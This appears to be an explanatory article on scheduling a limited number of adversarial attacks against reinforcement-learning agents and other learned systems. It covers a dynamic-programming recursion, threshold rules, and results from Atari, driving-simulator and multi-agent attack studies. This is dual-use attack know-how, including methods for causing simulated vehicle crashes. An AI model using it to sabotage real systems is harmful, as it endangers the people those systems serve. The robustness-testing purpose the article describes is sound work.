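# Optimal use of a limited attack budget against learned decision systems

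## The attacker's decision problem

A learned decision system bases its choices on training data or on continual learning. Examples include programs that play video games, controllers that steer vehicles, classifiers that flag fraudulent payments, and bandit algorithms, which find out by trial which of several options pays best. An adversary can make any of these systems go wrong. A slightly altered image can make a game-playing program choose the wrong move, and a run of false reports can lead a forecaster to rely on the wrong adviser. Adversarial machine learning is the study of such failures, and much of it concerns how to make a single attack succeed.

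Timing is a separate problem. An attacker limited to a few attacks, against a system that makes hundreds or thousands of decisions, has to choose when to use them, and sometimes does best by using none. People who test or defend these systems also need to know when attacks do the most damage, because a test with badly timed attacks makes a system look safer than it is.

The victim is the system under attack. An attack is a single action at one moment: changing an input, blocking a message, making a false report or altering a reward. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. In its terms, an attacker poisons a system by controlling part of its training data or labels, and evades it by altering its inputs after training. Some victims keep learning while in use, so training and use overlap.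 For these victims, poisoning covers any attack on the data or rewards they are still learning from.

An attack budget is a hard limit on the number, total size or total cost of attacks. A per-attack cost is fixed if every attack costs the attacker the same, and rising if later or more frequent attacks cost more, as when each attack makes whoever watches the system more suspicious. An attacker may face a budget, a cost or both. Unspent budget is worth nothing once the game is over, but skipping an attack saves its cost.

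A schedule is the rule or list that fixes the moments of attack, and the optimal schedule is the one with the greatest expected damage, net of any costs, within the budget. In *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017) express a hard budget by giving each step of the game a variable, equal to 1 if the attacker attacks there and 0 if not, and limiting the sum of these variables. A game of L steps has 2^L possible attack patterns. Even with exactly ten attacks in a hundred steps there are about 17 trillion, so trying them one by one is impractical. A list drawn up in advance may also be a poor plan when chance affects the game, since an attacker who watches the game can react to what happens.

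### The recursion

Dynamic programming avoids the enumeration. It solves a many-step decision problem backwards from the last step, storing the value of every situation. It needs a model of how one situation leads to the next, usually a Markov decision process, in which an agent's current state, its action and chance determine its next state, and each step brings a reward. For a vehicle, the state might be position and speed, the action a turn of the wheel, and the reward the distance covered without a crash.

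The victim acts in such a process. If the victim has finished learning, so that it always responds to a given situation in the same way, then the attacker faces a Markov decision process as well, with the same states and only two actions, attack or hold back. (For a victim that is still learning, what it has learned so far has to become part of the state.)

The state must also include the number of attacks left. *Timing is Everything* (Mguni, Sootla and colleagues, 2022) does this for agents that pay for every action, such as a trader who owes a fee on each transaction. It adds to the state a counter that drops by one with each action, and it imposes a large penalty if the counter falls below zero. The cap on the total number of actions then needs no separate treatment, because the best choice depends only on the current state.

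Let $d_t(s)$ be the damage of an attack at step $t$ in state $s$. It is the total reward that the victim can expect to lose, from that step to the end, if the attacker attacks now and never again. Defined this way, damage includes the after-effects of an attack as well as the loss in the same moment. Let $c$ be the cost of the attack, and let $V_t(s,b)$ be the best expected net damage that the attacker can still do from step $t$ onwards with $b$ attacks left. Then

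$$V_t(s,b)=\max\big\{\,E[V_{t+1}(s',b)],\;\; d_t(s)-c+E[V_{t+1}(s'',b-1)]\,\big\}.$$

The left-hand option is to hold back, which leads to a next state $s'$ with all $b$ attacks left. The right-hand option is to attack, which earns the attacker the damage minus the attack's cost and leads to a next state $s''$ with one fewer attack left. $E$ denotes the expectation over random outcomes. The value is zero after the last step and whenever no attacks are left.

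Starting from those two facts, the attacker works backwards through the game and fills in a table. With a hundred steps and ten attacks, the table has a thousand entries for each state of the victim. The method therefore handles long games easily but is hard to use when the victim has very many states.

A rising cost fits into the same formula. If the cost depends on how many attacks the attacker has already made, $c$ becomes a function of $b$, which contains that information. If it depends on how recent the last attack was, the state must also include the time since that attack.

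The same scheme extends to several attackers. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Cost Constrained Adversarial Attacks for Multiple Agent Systems*, include each attacker's unspent budget in the state and let the cost differ for each attacker-victim pair. They also consider budgets that refill at every step, as with a battery that keeps recharging. Unspent budget then doesn't carry over, so the state no longer needs to include it, and the only remaining decision is how to divide each step's budget among the victims.

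### What an attack has to beat

Attacking is the better option when the right-hand side of the recursion is the larger one. Rearranged, that condition reads

$$d_t(s) \;>\; c + E[V_{t+1}(s',b)] - E[V_{t+1}(s'',b-1)].$$

Suppose that an attack now does not change the opportunities for later attacks. The difference on the right is then the value of having one more attack left for the rest of the game, called the saved value. The attacker should attack only if the damage exceeds the cost plus the saved value. An attacker with more attacks than good opportunities to use them has a saved value of zero and needs only to compare the damage with the cost.

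Airlines faced the same problem when they had to decide how many cheap tickets to sell. In *An Introduction to Revenue Management*, van Ryzin and Talluri (2005) give a recursion in which a seller with $x$ seats left accepts a fare if and only if it is at least $V(x)-V(x-1)$, the revenue the seller can expect to lose later by having one seat fewer. They also show that this threshold falls as the number of seats grows and as departure approaches. An attacker with many attacks left, or little time, should therefore accept modest damage, while one with a single attack and a long game ahead should wait for a large opportunity.

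The simplest case is Littlewood's rule for two fares, which can be applied to an attacker with one attack left. Suppose the attacker can do damage 5 now or wait for a chance to do damage 9 that may never come. Waiting is worth 9 times the probability of that chance, so the attacker should attack now unless the probability is above 5/9, or about 56%.

The airline results assume that later demand does not depend on what the seller has done before. That assumption is questionable here because victims often react to earlier attacks. They may recover, become more fragile, or start to check their inputs.

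An attacker who does not know the damages in advance has to learn them, but the rule has the same form. Mguni and colleagues train two policies together, one that proposes an action and one that decides whether its benefit outweighs the penalty for acting. In one of their tests, a simulated car had to maintain its speed through three zones of a road, each with a different penalty for slowness. The car also received a fixed penalty every time it accelerated. As the acceleration penalty increased, the car prioritized the zones with the highest penalties for slowness.

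### Six steps and three attacks

Suppose an attacker has a budget of three attacks over six steps, and an attack at steps 1 to 6 would do damage 5, 2, 9, 7, 4 and 1 respectively. The attacker knows these numbers, and no attack changes the damage of another.

Take free attacks first. Working backwards, one attack is worth 4 from step 5 onwards. From step 4 onwards one, two or three attacks are worth 7, 11 or 12, and from step 3 onwards they are worth 9, 16 or 20. Step 2 offers too little to change these last figures. Now run forwards:

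- At step 1, with three attacks in hand, the saved value is 20 − 16 = 4. The damage is 5, so the attacker attacks.
- At step 2, with two left, the saved value is 16 − 9 = 7 against damage of 2, so the attacker holds back.
- At step 3 it is 11 − 7 = 4 against 9, and the attacker attacks again.
- At step 4 the last attack has a saved value of 4, which is the damage it could do at step 5. Step 4 offers 7, and the attacker spends it.

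The total is 21. Because the damages here are known and independent, the attacker could have picked the three largest numbers. The recursion is useful when chance or the victim's reactions make that impossible.

A heuristic is a simple scheduling rule that is not guaranteed to be optimal. Attacking at the first three steps yields 16, and attacking at every second step yields 18. The table adds three cost schedules: fixed at 6, rising from 4 for the first attack to 6 for the second and 8 for the third, and fixed at 10.

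| Steps attacked | Damage (free attacks) | Net at fixed cost 6 | Net at rising cost 4, 6, 8 | Net at fixed cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 4 | 21 | 3 | 3 | −9 |
| 3, 4 | 16 | 4 | 6 | −4 |
| 1, 3 | 14 | 2 | 4 | −6 |
| 1, 2, 3 (first three) | 16 | −2 | −2 | −14 |
| 1, 3, 5 (every second) | 18 | 0 | 0 | −12 |
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At a fixed cost of 6 per attack, only attacks at steps 3 and 4 do more damage than they cost. The best schedule has a net gain of 4 and leaves one attack unused. Both heuristics do a fair amount of damage, but neither achieves a net gain, and attacking at the first three steps is worse than not attacking at all.

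At the rising cost, two attacks again do best. They cost 10 together and net 6, and a third would add damage of 5 at a cost of 8. A greedy rule, which ignores later steps, does worse. In this example it attacks whenever the damage on offer exceeds the cost of the next attack, so it attacks at step 1, where the damage is 5 and the cost is 4. This raises the cost of the next attack to 6, which is less than the damage at step 3, and the cost of the one after to 8, which is more than the damage at step 4. The greedy rule nets 4, a third less than the best schedule, although each of its attacks does more damage than it costs. The recursion doesn't attack at step 1 because the saved value there is 3. The later steps are worth 6 with all three attacks left, but only 3 after one early attack. Cost plus saved value is 7, more than the damage of 5.

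At a fixed cost of 10, no attack is worthwhile, not even at step 3. The optimal schedule is therefore the no-attack policy, and a larger budget would not change that.

### A price in place of a budget

A fixed attack budget links the decisions at all steps, because an attack used at one step is unavailable at another. The attacker can separate these decisions by removing the limit and subtracting a fixed penalty from the damage of each attack. In the six-step example, the attacker then attacks every step where the damage exceeds the penalty. Any penalty between 4 and 5 selects steps 1, 3 and 4, which is the best schedule for a budget of three. The penalty is a Lagrange multiplier, set so that the number of attacks matches the budget. It is used only to find the schedule, so the total damage is still 21.

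Hugh Everett proposed this use of multipliers for general allocation problems in 1963, in *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources*. Suppose that schedule $x$ maximizes damage minus $\lambda$ times the number of attacks, with $\lambda \ge 0$, and that schedule $y$ uses no more attacks than $x$. Then the damage from $y$ is at most the damage from $x$ minus $\lambda$ times the number of attacks $y$ saves. So $y$ does no more damage than $x$, and $x$ is optimal for the budget it uses.

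Everett called the method "fail-safe" because any solution it finds is correct, but he warned that it may not find one. Brooks and Geoffrion write in *Finding Everett's Lagrange Multipliers by Linear Programming* (1966) that for many practical problems, no Lagrange multiplier gives a solution that uses exactly the given budget. This difficulty goes away if the attacker can randomise between schedules and only has to stay within the budget on average.

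*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) establishes the corresponding result for Markov decision processes. If the limits apply to expected totals and some policy stays strictly within them, replacing the limits with the best choice of penalties leaves the optimal value unchanged. However, a limit on the average is looser than a hard cap. An attacker limited to an average of three attacks per game may use six in one game and none in the next, which a hard cap of three forbids. The difference matters a good deal when attacks work together, but hardly at all when they are independent and their damages are known.

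### Attacks that depend on each other

Suppose that a lone attack does 1 unit of damage, that two attacks in a row do 5 in total, and that the attacker's payoff is the damage minus 2 for each attack. An attacker with a budget of one attack would net 1 − 2 = −1 by using it, and so should not attack. With a budget of two, the attacker can net 5 − 4 = 1 by attacking twice in a row, and so should use both.

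The recursion gives this result once the state records whether there was an attack at the previous step. An attack that follows another does 4 damage at a cost of 2, for a net gain of 2. Without a previous attack, it does 1 damage and nets −1, so the attacker would skip it. At the first of two steps, holding back is worth 0 and attacking is worth 1 − 2 + 2 = 1. The right-hand side of the attack rule now includes a negative term, because the first attack makes the second more valuable. A greedy rule that compares only present damage with present cost would never attack. The airline result that each extra unit is worth less than the one before also fails, because the first attack in the budget adds nothing and the second adds 1.

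Charging the attacker for each attack also fails to produce the best plan for this pair. With a hard budget of one, the best plan is a lone attack, which does damage of 1. But the attacker prefers the pair, which does damage of 5, at any charge below 2.5 and prefers not to attack at any charge above it, so no charge makes a lone attack the best choice. If the budget of one applied only on average, the attacker could toss a coin between making both attacks and making none, for an expected damage of 2.5. The hard cap therefore reduces the damage by 1.5.

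*The Lagrangian Structure of Cost-Penalized Active Feature Acquisition* (2026) bounds this loss for a related problem, choosing which measurements to take within a budget before making a prediction. The loss is at most the difference in value between the two plans on either side of the budget. For the pair, those plans are no attack and two attacks, so the bound is 5. This bound is correct but loose, and it shows that a price can guarantee little when the jump between neighbouring plans is large.

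Increasing returns give the attacker a reason to concentrate its budget. *Optimal allocation in combat models with multiple battlefields* (2026) studies an army that gains increasing returns from massing its units. At least one optimal plan saturates some battlefields, sends a partial force to at most one other, and leaves the rest alone. Dynamic programming finds such a plan in time that grows with the size of the army and the square of the number of battlefields.

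Zero attacks can be optimal for three reasons. The cost of an attack may be too high, as with the cost of 10 in the six-step example. The budget may fall below a useful minimum, as when it covers only half of a pair. Early attacks may also spoil later ones. Suppose the first attack of the pair may alert the victim, the attacker can see when this has happened, and a second attack then does nothing. The first attack loses 1 for certain and allows a gain of 2 only if the victim stays unaware. If the probability of that is below one half, the best plan is not to attack, even with the full budget of two. Whether real victims meet any of these conditions depends on damages and costs that have to be measured, and research on game-playing agents, controllers, forecasters, learning algorithms and fraud classifiers tests all three.

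## Choosing moments to attack game-playing and driving agents

Lin and colleagues wrote their on/off formula for attacks on deep reinforcement-learning agents that play Atari video games. Such an agent uses a neural network to choose a move from the last four screen images, and it has learned by trial and error which moves bring points. At about the same time, Huang and colleagues (2017) attacked similar agents by slightly altering every image. Lin and colleagues objected that many of these alterations achieve nothing and that constant interference is easier to detect. In Pong, a table-tennis game, a wrong move while the ball is far away does no harm because the agent has time to correct it, but a wrong move just as the ball arrives loses the point.

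Their full problem has two unknowns at each step $t$: the on/off variable $b_t$ and the change to the image, $\delta_t$. The attacker solves

$$\min_{b,\,\delta}\; E\big[R(\bar s_1,\dots,\bar s_L)\big]\quad\text{with}\quad \bar s_t=s_t+b_t\,\delta_t,\quad b_t\in\{0,1\},\quad \sum_t b_t\le\Gamma,$$

where $s_t$ is the true image, $\bar s_t$ is what the agent sees, $R$ is the agent's total reward and $\Gamma$ is the attack budget.

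This is a mixed-integer program, which combines yes/no choices with continuous ones and is generally hard to solve. The game makes it harder because each attack changes the agent's move and therefore every later image. Dynamic programming is also impractical because each state consists of four 84-by-84-pixel images, so the number of possible states is enormous. Lin and colleagues therefore separated when to attack from how to attack, and used a heuristic to decide when.

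### The victim's confidence as a signal

The heuristic relies on the victim's own preferences. Some agents, such as those trained with the algorithm A3C, output a probability $\pi(s,a)$ for each move $a$ in situation $s$. The attacker computes the gap between the most and the least preferred move,

$$c(s)=\max_a \pi(s,a)-\min_a \pi(s,a),$$

and attacks whenever $c(s)$ is at least a threshold $\beta$. Agents trained with another algorithm, DQN, output an estimate of future reward for each move, and the attacker first converts these estimates into probabilities. Lin and colleagues take a large gap as a sign that the choice of move matters. In Pong the gap is small while the ball is far away and large when it is about to reach the paddle. At the chosen moments, the attacker alters the image so that the agent makes the move it had preferred least.

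The rule was tested on A3C and DQN agents in five games: Ms. Pac-Man, Pong, Seaquest, Qbert and Chopper Command. On average, attacking 25% of the steps reduced the reward as much as attacking all of them. The DQN agents were more vulnerable than the A3C agents in most games, though not in Pong. The reductions in reward are shown only as curves, so 25% is the only figure that summarizes the rule's performance.

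The threshold $\beta$ works like the fixed penalty that can replace a budget. The rule would be optimal for the number of attacks it uses if $c(s)$ were the true damage of an attack and attacks did not affect one another. Neither condition holds. The gap $c(s)$ measures how strongly the agent prefers a move, which may differ a good deal from how much reward it would lose by making another. The rule also doesn't enforce the budget $\Gamma$. The attacker adjusts $\beta$ until the average number of attacks is about right, but the number varies from game to game. Unlike the threshold in the recursion, $\beta$ stays the same throughout the game.

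*Minimalistic Attacks* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2019) also uses a threshold, but applies it to the entropy of the agent's probabilities instead of Lin's gap between the most and least likely moves. Entropy measures uncertainty, scaled here from 0, when the agent is sure of its move, to 1, when all moves are equally likely. The attacker strikes when entropy is low. The difference matters when an agent is torn between two good moves and certain that a third is bad. Lin's attack pushes the agent towards the bad move, so the gap is the relevant measure. Qu's attack only makes the agent switch to some other move, and switching between two good moves does it little harm.

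Qu and colleagues also limited the attack to a few pixels per image and to an attacker who can see the agent's outputs but not its internal workings. Their most striking result is from Breakout, in which the agent has five lives and loses one each time it misses the ball. Changing one pixel in an average of six frames out of about 535, or roughly one frame per life, reduced a DQN agent's score from 224 to 13.7. The score of an agent trained with a different algorithm, PPO2, fell markedly after 27 attacked frames.

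Two details of this study affect how to read the others. Successful attacks end the game sooner, so the percentage of frames attacked depends partly on how well the attack worked, and the number of frames attacked is easier to interpret. The same threshold also led to far fewer attacks on DQN agents than on the other agents, which Qu and colleagues attribute to converting reward estimates into probabilities. A threshold tuned on one agent may therefore be useless on another.

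In *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies* (2017), Kos and Song tried attacking every Nth frame and also used the victim's value function, its estimate of the reward still to come, to decide when to attack. A high estimate means the agent has much to lose, but its next move may not matter, for example when it is in a strong position and the ball is travelling away from it.

*Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared these timing rules in Breakout. A DQN agent's score fell from 356 to 34 when the attacker altered every frame, to 31 under Kos and Song's method and to 58 under Lin's rule. The order changed when the attacker had no access to the agent's internals and had to prepare the alterations on a substitute network. The scores were then 118, 88 and 68, respectively, so Lin's rule did the most damage. The methods used different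 numbers of attacks, so these scores don't rank them for a fixed budget, but they do show that the best rule depends on what the attacker knows.

### Looking a few steps ahead

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, criticized Lin's rule for considering only the current step. Their critical-point attack estimates the consequences instead. The attacker first trains a model that predicts the next state from the current state and the agent's action. At each step of the game, the attacker then does the following:

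1. Predict the state $M$ steps ahead if the agent is left alone.
2. For every sequence of wrong actions that the attacker could force over the next $N$ steps, predict the state $M$ steps ahead, with the agent acting normally once the forced actions are over.
3. Compare the two predictions on a measure of danger. If the difference exceeds a threshold $\Delta$, carry out the attack, and otherwise wait one step and repeat.

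The measure of danger depends on the task. In the driving simulator TORCS, it is the car's distance from the middle of the road. In Pong and Breakout, it is the distance between paddle and ball, multiplied by the probability that the ball is heading for the edge the agent defends. Sun and colleagues tried using predicted reward instead, but predictions further ahead were less accurate.

Their second method, the antagonist attack, trains a separate agent to choose when to attack. The table shows how many attacked steps each method needed for a similar effect. The Atari figures are for a single life.

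| Task | Lin's threshold rule | Critical-point attack | Antagonist attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Breakout | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| TORCS | about 80 of 400 | 1 | not tested |

Looking ahead helps in the two Atari games because a single wrong move leaves the agent time to recover. Sun and colleagues found that they had to force at least two wrong moves in a row to stop the paddle from reaching the ball. A rule that scores each frame separately doesn't account for this, so it may use several attacks before two happen to land in a row. The critical-point attack evaluates the two together.

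In TORCS, Lin's rule had a different weakness. It mostly attacked on straights, where the agent earns reward quickly and strongly prefers to steer straight ahead, but where one wrong turn of the wheel does little harm. The critical-point attack tended to strike as the car approached a corner, where it is less stable and a single wrong steering angle can cause a crash. The crash usually comes a couple of steps after the attack, so Sun and colleagues set $M$ to 3 and let the agent try to recover before they measured the danger. On test drives, the method predicted correctly in 81.5% of cases whether an attack would cause a crash.

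Lin's rule also can't be applied directly to most controllers, because it needs a finite list of moves with a probability for each. The original TORCS agent outputs one steering angle from a continuous range, so there is no most or least preferred move to compare. To test the rule, Sun and colleagues had to train another driver that chose from a fixed set of angles. The critical-point attack avoids this problem because it needs only the predicted result of each action. It tried 200 steering angles at every step.

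An attacker who relies on prediction needs a reliable model, and Sun and colleagues trained theirs on about 20 million frames. Lin and colleagues had already run into this limit with a second method, the enchanting attack, which predicts future images and lures the agent towards a chosen state. It succeeded more than 70% of the time over up to 40 steps in three of the five games. It did worse in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where enemies appear at random and the predictions were less accurate.

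The critical-point attack is also greedy, because it uses the first opportunity that passes $\Delta$, regardless of whether a better one will come. In the terms of the recursion, $\Delta$ stands in for the cost of an attack plus its saved value, and the attacker sets it by experiment. If it is too low, the attacker uses the budget on a minor opportunity, and if it is too high, no moment qualifies. Values between 9 and 56 worked in Pong and between 23 and 43 in Breakout. The wide range in Pong suggests that good opportunities there are about equally useful, which is when a greedy rule loses least.

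### Training an attacker to choose

The antagonist attack uses a neural network, the antagonist, to choose when to attack, so it needs no measure of danger. At each step the antagonist takes the state as input and outputs a number between 0 and 1 and a wrong action. If the number is above 0.5, the attacker makes the victim take that action. The antagonist's reward is the victim's reward with the sign reversed, so it learns by trial and error which interventions reduce the victim's reward most. A counter stops it after $N$ attacks. In simulated robot tasks, Sun and colleagues needed one attack to significantly cut the reward of a hopping robot, two for a balancing pendulum, three for a two-legged walker and five for a running robot.

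The recursion requires the number of attacks left as an input, but the antagonist in this design doesn't see the counter that enforces the budget. It therefore behaves the same way with five attacks left as with one, and can't learn to save its last attack.

In *Sharpening the Spear* (Fan, Lei and Chang, 2025), the attacker's state includes the number of attacks left and the action the victim was about to take. The victims are driving agents that have to turn left across traffic at a junction without lights or merge onto a main road in the traffic simulator SUMO. A drive lasts at most 30 steps. With a budget of four attacks, the attacker caused collisions in 56% to 83% of drives, using about three attacks on average. Without attacks, the collision rate was 0% to 2%.

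A tight budget makes such an attacker learn slowly, because it gets few attempts in each drive and most of them bring no reward. Fan and colleagues first trained a network to imitate successful attacks from earlier experiments. They then trained the attacker to stay close to this guide at first and to rely on it less as it improved. Adding the guide raised the collision rate from 39% to 81% in one of six combinations of victim and scenario. It made almost no difference in two others, and in another it lowered the rate from 66% to 56%.

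The guide's results show how much timing and choice of action matter. Two attackers were tested against the same merging agent, each with a budget of four attacks and the same limit on the size of each change. The imitation network caused collisions in 16% of drives and used nearly four attacks, while the fully trained attacker caused them in 83% and used fewer than three. Testing the agent only with the imitation network would therefore greatly overestimate its safety.

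Even the trained attacker is probably not optimal. The simulation restarts as soon as the budget is used up, so the attacker gets no reward for a crash that happens a few steps after its last attack. In TORCS, crashes typically happened after such a delay. Fan and colleagues also compared their method only with other trained attackers, all built on the same learning algorithm.

### Effects that build up over time

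An attack can do more than cause one wrong move if the victim carries the error forward, or if later attacks build on it. He and colleagues designed an attack to exploit this. A neural network takes the recent states, the victim's actions and its own earlier alterations as input, and produces the next alteration to fit with the previous ones. The attack alters every frame, limiting the size of each alteration but not their number, so it does not choose moments. It is still relevant to timing because it shows how much coordination between attacks helps.

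In Breakout, with full access to the victim, the coordinated attack left four different agents with scores of 6 to 8. Altering each frame separately left them with 34 to 41. Both attacks alter every frame, so the difference isn't due to how often they attack. In a football simulation, the uncoordinated attacks often made the player lose the ball, while the coordinated one tended to make it pass to the opposing side. The gap was wider for agents that had trained against attacks. One such agent scored 17.9 in Pong, where 21 is a perfect score, and still scored 15.1 under Lin's rule. The coordinated attack reduced it to −10.2. If much of that advantage came from attacking consecutive frames, an attacker with a small budget would do better to attack in one block than to spread its attacks out.

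Tests on world-model agents support that idea. These agents learn an internal model of their environment, plan with it, and keep a running memory of the situation. In *ARB4WM*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) attacked four such agents in simulated control tasks on fixed schedules: every frame, the first or second half of the task, or every second, fourth or sixth frame. They scored performance on a scale where 1 is the top score and averaged it over several perturbation sizes.

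One of the agents, Dreamer, was tested with an attack that makes its memory conflict with what it sees. It scored 0.585 when every frame was attacked, 0.748 when only the first half were, 0.802 when only the second half were, and 0.803 when every second frame was. Of the last three schedules, which use the same number of attacks, attacking the first half did the most harm. Zhang and colleagues explain that early errors enter the agent's memory before it has settled and stay there after the attack stops. Early errors also have more time to do damage.

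Attacking every fourth frame gave a score of 0.950, close to the 0.966 from random noise on the same schedule, apparently because the clean images in between let the agent correct its memory. Lin's rule also attacked 25% of the steps, but it matched a continuous attack. The agents and tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but the contrast is what one would expect if the choice of steps matters more than their number. Zhang and colleagues tested no rule that reacts to the state of the game, so their results for sparse attacks probably understate what a well-timed attacker could do.

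A tester could search for better schedules automatically. The method in *WMAttack* (2026) searches over attack types, settings and schedules. It starts with settings that worked on similar tasks, then adjusts them based on the reward lost, the instability of the agent's actions, the variation between runs and the resources each evaluation takes. The budget here is the number of test runs available to the tester, not a limit on the attacker in the game.

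### Teams of agents

When several agents work together, the attacker also has to choose which ones to attack. Early work on sparse attacks mostly concerned single agents. *Sparse Adversarial Attack in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu and Zhang, 2022) extended it to cooperative teams. The usual test is the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, in which a small squad has to win a battle and each unit is a separate agent.

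The number of options grows quickly with the number of agents. Suppose a team has five agents with ten possible actions each, and the attacker can take over any number of them for one step. Each agent can be left alone or forced into one of ten actions, which gives 11^5, or 161,051, options at every step. If the attacker first decides which agents to take over and chooses their actions later, the first decision has only 2^5, or 32, options.

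*Budget-Efficient Attacks and Robustness Training for Cooperative MARL* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) presents an attack with two levels. One decides when to attack and which agents to take over, and the other chooses the replacement actions. In StarCraft battles, the attack did more damage than earlier attacks with the same budget. Teams that trained against it became substantially more robust to takeovers lasting a few steps, and the training used fewer resources than earlier methods. The paper compared the attack with other attacks, not with a true optimum, so a better-timed attack might still defeat the retrained teams.

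Attacks on different agents can also reinforce one another. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, attack one agent and then the teammates that come to its aid. The first attack draws the teammates into a position where attacking them does more harm. Training against this attack made teams more robust.

Attacking more often during training does not always improve it. In the training method of *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the probability of an attack varies at random between a minimum and a maximum. When the minimum was too high, attacks were so frequent that the team learned its task badly. The method also hides part of what some agents can see, and teams did best when it hid a moderate amount. A defender who trains a team against attacks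 therefore also has to schedule the attacks to limit the harm to learning.

### Missing optima and missing costs

None of these studies measured how far its schedule was from the best possible one. The table shows what each study tested its attack against and whether an attack carried any penalty beyond using up part of a budget.

| Study | Tested against | Cost beyond the count |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | attacking every step | none |
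| Qu and colleagues | other thresholds for the same rule | none |
| Sun and colleagues | Lin's threshold rule | none |
| Fan and colleagues | other trained attackers | none in training, a small discount in one score |
| He and colleagues | earlier attacks, including two timing methods | none, but a limit on size |
| Zhang and colleagues | fixed schedules and random noise | none |
| *Budget-Efficient Attacks and Robustness Training for Cooperative MARL* | earlier attacks with the same budget | none |

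Not knowing the optimal attack schedule matters more to defenders than to attackers. If a heuristic ruins an agent's score with six attacks, then six are enough, and the optimal schedule would do at least as much damage. But a failed heuristic is only weak evidence that the agent is safe, because better-timed attacks might succeed. Showing that an agent is safe against a given budget requires either an exact solution, which is feasible for small decision problems, or a certified lower bound on the agent's reward.

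Lin, Sun and their colleagues want few attacks because frequent ones are easier to detect, but they count only the number of attacks, not the resources each one uses. Other researchers have measured computing time. He and colleagues report that in Pong, Lin's rule took 13.4 milliseconds per altered image, compared with 5.3 for altering every frame, partly because the attacker has to look for critical frames. In a game that runs in real time, that delay could make the attacker miss the critical frame.

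Fan and colleagues come closest to setting a fixed penalty for each attack. One of their scores multiplies the collision rate by $e^{-0.05n}$, where $n$ is the average number of attacks, so each attack reduces the score by about 5%. The ranking of attackers depends on the coefficient 0.05. Against one merging agent, an attacker that caused collisions in 66% of drives with 2.5 attacks scored higher than one that caused them in 60% with 1.6. If the coefficient were 0.11, the second attacker would score higher. Even when an attacker uses a full budget of four attacks, the penalty is only about 18%, so practically any attacker that causes crashes scores higher than one that never attacks.

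## Computing the best schedule exactly in small decision problems

When a decision problem has few enough states to go through in full, the recursion can compute the optimal attack schedule, which the studies of game-playing and driving agents lacked. This requires knowing the victim's policy (the rule the victim uses to choose actions) and the rules for how the world moves from one state to the next.

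### The victim as part of the world

Against a victim that has finished learning, the attacker has a Markov decision process of its own to solve. Russo and Proutiere (2019), in *Optimal Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Policies*, worked out the details for an attacker who falsifies what the victim sees. The world is in state $s$, the attacker shows the victim a false state $\bar s$, and the victim picks an action that would suit $\bar s$. The chance that the world moves on to $s'$ is

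$$\bar P(s'\mid s,\bar s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid\bar s)\,P(s'\mid s,a),$$

where $\pi(a\mid\bar s)$ is the probability that the victim takes action $a$ when it believes it is in $\bar s$, and $P$ describes how the world responds to actions. The attacker's actions are the false states, and the attacker's reward is the victim's reward with the sign reversed.

Russo and Proutiere computed the optimal attack for a problem small enough to check by eye. A victim on a six-by-six grid has to reach the top-left or bottom-right corner in as few steps as possible, and the attacker can make it believe that it is on a neighbouring square. The optimal attack keeps the victim from ever reaching either corner from 27 of the 34 possible starting squares. A heuristic that steers the victim away from the action it likes best traps it from only 10 squares, while one that steers it towards the action it values least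 traps it from 26. Without the exact solution, nobody could have known that the second heuristic is close to optimal here and the first is not.

McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, extended the result to attackers who can also change the true state, the victim's action or its reward. They split each step into four moments, one for each kind of interference, and let the attacker's state record what has already happened in that step. An optimal attack can then be computed in polynomial time, which grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the victim's world. If the attacker can alter rewards, this requires that there be finitely many possible rewards. An attacker who doesn't know the world or the policy can learn an optimal attack from a polynomial number of trial interactions.

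These formulations limit the attacker to a list of permitted manipulations in each situation, but they do not cap the number of attacks. A cap can be added by including the number of attacks used so far in the state. In a game of $T$ steps, this count takes at most $T+1$ values, so the computation stays polynomial.

In their example, the victim crosses a ten-by-ten grid in 20 steps. It earns 1 for every step it spends at the goal and loses 20 whenever it enters a lava square. Without an attack, it scores 3. The attacker can act only in two unmonitored regions at the edges. Falsifying the victim's position there lowers the score to −100, and replacing its moves lowers it to −160. Physically moving the victim only lowers the score to 0, although it looks like the most powerful of the three attacks, because a victim dropped into lava walks straight out again. The optimum depends heavily on what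 the attacker can change.

### The trap that a short-sighted attacker misses

*Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) opens with an example of two attackers that shows why planning matters. The short-sighted attacker keeps the victim from taking its best action at each step. The stronger one leads the victim into a trap, which may mean letting it take an action it prefers.

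Consider a small example with the same structure as one of their proofs. A victim starts at a fork. One branch ends with a reward of 5. The other leads to a junction, where the correct turn gives a reward of 10 and the wrong turn gives nothing. The victim heads for the junction with probability 0.8 and turns correctly there with probability 0.7. Its expected reward is therefore 0.7 × 10 = 7 at the junction and 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 5 = 6.6 at the start. Suppose an attack can shift the first probability by 0.2 and the second by 0.4.

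| Attacks | Chance of going to the junction | Chance of the right turn | Victim's expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Short-sighted, both steps | 0.6 | 0.3 | 3.8 |
| Junction only | 0.8 | 0.3 | 3.4 |
| Optimal, both steps | 1.0 | 0.3 | 3.0 |

The short-sighted attacker pushes the victim away from the junction, which looked like the better branch, and so keeps it from the place where the second attack would hurt it most. That attacker would have done better not to attack at the first step. The optimal attacker pushes the victim *towards* the junction. On its own, this attack would help the victim by raising its expected reward from 6.6 to 7, so a rule that scores each attack separately would never choose it.

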